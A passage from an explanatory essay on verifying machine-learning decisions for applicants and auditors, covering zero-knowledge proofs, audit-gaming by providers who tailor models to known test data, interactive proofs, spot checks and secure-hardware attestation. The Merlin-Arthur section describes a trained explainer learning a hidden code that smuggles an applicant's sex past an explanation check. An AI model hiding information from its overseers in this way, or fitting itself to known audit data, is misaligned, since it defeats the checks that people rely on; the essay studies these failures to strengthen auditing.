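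The bank could extend the proof to cover faithfulness by drawing 300 fresh variants in the same way and proving how often the line and the model agree on them. The applicant would then know the rate of agreement to within about 8 percentage points, but only for artificial cases near her, not for real applicants. Even a faithful explanation may not be informative, because the proof doesn't limit how the model can behave beyond the tested points.

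The proof is also tied to particular input data, and it will pass even if the bank's file still includes the repaid loan. However, to check the proof the applicant needs every input the bank used, including data it bought from a credit agency, so she would see the wrong figure and could challenge it.

An unlawful policy can also pass the cryptographic check. The bank with two pass marks could commit to a model that contains both and explain each refusal honestly. If the letter names only the five inputs with the largest weights and birthplace ranks sixth, the applicant will not learn that her birthplace counted against her.

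Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider can train a biased model that still produces harmless explanations, and then give valid proofs of those explanations. They suggest adding a proof that the provider trained the model as declared. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for the tree-based method XGBoost. The bank proves that it knows a dataset from which the declared training program produces the committed model, without revealing either the dataset or the model. It could no longer adjust the parameters by hand or add a hidden goal to the training, but it would still choose the dataset.

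### Models prepared for the audit

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a provider can do with that choice. The paper studies schemes in which a provider proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. Commitments stop the provider from changing the model after the audit, which was the danger in Yan and Zhang's work, but the provider can still prepare the model for the audit beforehand.

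Suppose an insurer saves money by rejecting claims, and an auditor requires 95 per cent accuracy on a set of test claims. If the insurer knows the test claims in advance, it can construct training data from which an ordinary training program produces a model that handles those claims correctly but most others badly. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same population, even though every proof was valid. A proof of training would not have exposed the problem, because the provider trained the model correctly on the manipulated data. Standard statistical tests for differences between the training and audit data did not expose it either.

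Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed, though the cryptography in these schemes is not broken. Several of the papers do not specify when the provider learns the audit data, or suggest public datasets, which a provider can study before it commits.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws a random test set, and then to prove how the model performs on that set. Because the test set is independent of the model and its training data, a good result is evidence of how the model performs on the whole population. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent and passes any model with up to 7 per cent errors on 10,000 test cases. A model that meets the target will fail less than once in 1,000 audits, and a model with a true error rate above 9 per cent will pass less than once in 1,000. With 40,000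 cases and a pass mark of 6 per cent, the 9 per cent threshold falls to 7 per cent.

Likewise, if an auditor wants to certify how often a bank's anchors fail, the bank must commit to its model and explanation method before it learns which applicants the auditor will use. The next audit needs new applicants, because the bank has seen the old ones. Luck and colleagues could not extend this remedy to privacy certificates, which depend on the training data as well as on how the model treats new cases.

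### Checking a result with little work

A proof that the bank followed a procedure is no evidence that the procedure worked well. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, using the example of a client who pays a company to train a model. The company can follow its instructions and still deliver a poor model if the data were bad or the training went wrong. They ask whether the client can check the model's quality with much less data than training requires.

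The method is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with few resources questions a more powerful prover that may be lying. The prover claims that a model makes at most ε more errors than the best model of an agreed type. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of this with high probability. No prover, whatever its computing power, may have more than a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a worse model.

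The verifier can measure a model's error rate on a random sample, but judging whether a rate of 15 per cent is good is harder because it depends on what the best model could achieve. Suppose the prover is a bank that approves everyone whose income is above a single cut-off and claims that no other cut-off would do much better. The bank points out that 10 per cent of past borrowers earned less than £25,000 and repaid, while another 10 per cent earned more than £30,000 and defaulted. A cut-off of £25,000 or more wrongly rejects everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves everyone in the second, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 10 per cent. The verifier can check both percentages to within 2 points with about 5,500 random records.

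For rules that combine many such cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for verification grows only with the square root of the number needed for training. If training takes on the order of 10,000 cases, verification takes on the order of 100. They also construct a type of model for which verification needs about as many cases as training. Shafer (2026), summarising later work with Mutreja in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, reports that no type of model allows more than this square-root saving as its complexity grows.

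These guarantees hold for any population, but they concern the model's accuracy, not its explanations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives protocols for any property that is an average of yes-or-no results. The paper applies them to accuracy and group fairness, and an anchor's failure rate is also such an average.

The simplest protocol they discuss is a spot check. To estimate how often an anchor fails to within one percentage point, an auditor draws 18,445 random people from the anchor's region and asks the bank for the model's output on each. After the bank has answered, the auditor chooses 299 of them at random and independently obtains the true output for each. If the bank falsified at least 1 per cent of its answers, this check has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The bank does most of the computation, and any number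 of auditors can repeat the check with little effort.

The auditor needs a trustworthy source for those 299 outputs. A bank that had committed to its model could supply zero-knowledge proofs for them and would not have to prove the other 18,146. The auditor would still have to find all 18,445 people. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of random people cannot fall much below this order of magnitude, however much the prover helps. The auditor would not need to find real people if a program that both sides can run generated artificial applicants, but the result would then apply only to artificial applicants.

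A verifier can do even less work if two provers with opposing interests take part. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a verifier who must choose the more accurate of two models. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a bank's secret model is more accurate than a simple one that a consumer organisation wants the bank to publish. Both sides report the two models' outputs and the true outcomes for the same random applicants. If the reports differ, the regulator checks one disputed value and uses the report of the side that was right. One check is enough if one side is honest and both sides can run both models. The bank would therefore have to let the organisation at least query its secret model.

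### Merlin and Arthur

Interactive proofs can also be built into the model that makes the decisions. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a classifier in which the deciding program, Arthur, receives only a few of a person's features. During training, a cooperative program called Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the right answer, while an adversary called Morgana selects features that lead to the wrong one. Arthur is not told which program chose the features and may answer "don't know". Merlin's selected features serve as the explanation.

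The adversary is meant to stop Merlin and Arthur from communicating in a hidden code. Wäldchen and colleagues demonstrated this problem on the Adult data, with relationship and marital status removed. They trained Arthur, the classifier, to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show it a single feature, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without an adversary, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could then tell the sexes apart by which feature it received, even though the explanations looked harmless.

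Morgana can exploit such a code by showing a woman's education, so that Arthur mistakes the woman for a man. When Wäldchen and colleagues required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid sex again and the discrimination stopped, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to guessing.

The guarantee concerns average precision, which is how often people who share a person's displayed features belong to the same class as that person. Let ε_c be Arthur's failure rate with Merlin's features and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each taken for whichever class is worse. An auditor can measure both on test data. If the two classes are equally common, average precision is at least

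1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s).

The factor k depends on two assumptions. It rises if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding features, and also if the data have what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and k = 1, average precision is at least 93 per cent. With k = 50, the guarantee falls to 44 per cent, which is useless when the two classes are equally common.

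A hypothetical example shows how k could be that large. Suppose every refused applicant has exactly one of fifty hobbies, with each hobby equally common among them, while one approved applicant in fifty has all fifty hobbies and the rest have none. Each hobby is then equally common in both groups, so knowing that an applicant has it does not help predict the decision. Merlin could still justify every refusal by citing a hobby, while Morgana could cite a hobby to wrongly justify refusal for only one approved applicant in fifty.

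Nobody can yet measure this structure in a complex dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where it exists, it would be hard for Merlin to exploit. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the guarantee calculated without taking the structure into account. The assumption about Morgana's strength is easier to meet for tabular data. With 14 inputs, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven, so an auditor's own Morgana can try them all.

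The guarantee is an average, so it does not establish the precision of any one applicant's explanation. An average precision of 93 per cent implies only that at least 65 per cent of people receive features with a precision above 80 per cent. The guarantee also does not rule out discrimination through related facts. When Wäldchen and colleagues left marital status and relationship in the data, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. A bank would also have to replace its existing model with one of this kind, which may be less accurate. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from raw inputs to higher-level concepts.

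### Large models and secure hardware

ExpProof's networks are tiny compared with a language model that reads applications. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for checking AI assessments of research grants. The system relies on secure hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs, which Bicakci considers too computationally demanding for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters.

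Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the software and data loaded at the start and signs a report containing the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. An outsider then checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the approved model, and that the report responds to a fresh challenge, so it can't be a copy of an old one. In Bicakci's design, each applicant's record links the submitted document, the model, the scoring rules and the result.

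A bank could run its model and explanation software in this way at close to normal speed. The attestation would cover much the same claim as ExpProof's proof, that the declared software produced this letter from this applicant's data. But the applicant would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its protection of the signing keys, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions. As Bicakci stresses, attestation does not show that an assessment was fair or correct. Someone must also have examined the approved model, because a matching hash shows only that the bank used it.

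Other researchers reduce the computation needed for cryptographic checks by accepting weaker guarantees. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe two such systems: IMMACULATE, which generates proofs for only a random sample of a model's answers, and Priveri, which mixes in test inputs to catch a provider using the wrong model. Priveri took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance that a provider can answer from a substitute model undetected, but the limit depends on what kinds of substitute the verifier expects.

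Sampling suits a regulator better than an applicant. A bank that provides proofs for a random 1 per cent of its letters will probably be caught if it falsifies hundreds of them, but an applicant who receives a false letter has only a 1 per cent chance that it is in the sample.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers full zero-knowledge proofs for language models. A provider can prove that its committed model achieves a stated score on a public set of texts. The proof does not cover other texts, so if the provider knew the public texts before committing to the model, the gap that Luck and colleagues describe remains.

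### Who would check for the applicant

Checking an ExpProof proof takes a fraction of a second, but few applicants would know how to do it. They could not rely on software from the bank, since a dishonest bank could make it approve every proof. A consumer organisation could offer an independent checker, and a regulator could keep the register of commitments. The applicant would paste her letter and the proof into the checker, which would look up the commitment in force when the bank refused her.

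Yadav and colleagues expect the customer to verify the proof herself, while Bicakci gives the task to an auditor or appeal board that can act for an aggrieved applicant. The choice of checker matters less with zero-knowledge proofs than in an ordinary audit, because the checker never sees the model. The bank therefore has no trade secret to protect from the checker and no reason to insist on choosing the auditor. An applicant who distrusts one checker can use another, but she has to show the checker her financial data unless she runs the verification software on her own computer.

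Only a regulator or court can make the bank supply a proof or answer for a false letter. It would need the power to require a commitment before the bank uses a model, and to treat a missing or invalid proof as a breach of the duty to explain. It could repeat the applicant's check in under a second, without asking the bank for its model or appointing an expert to examine it.
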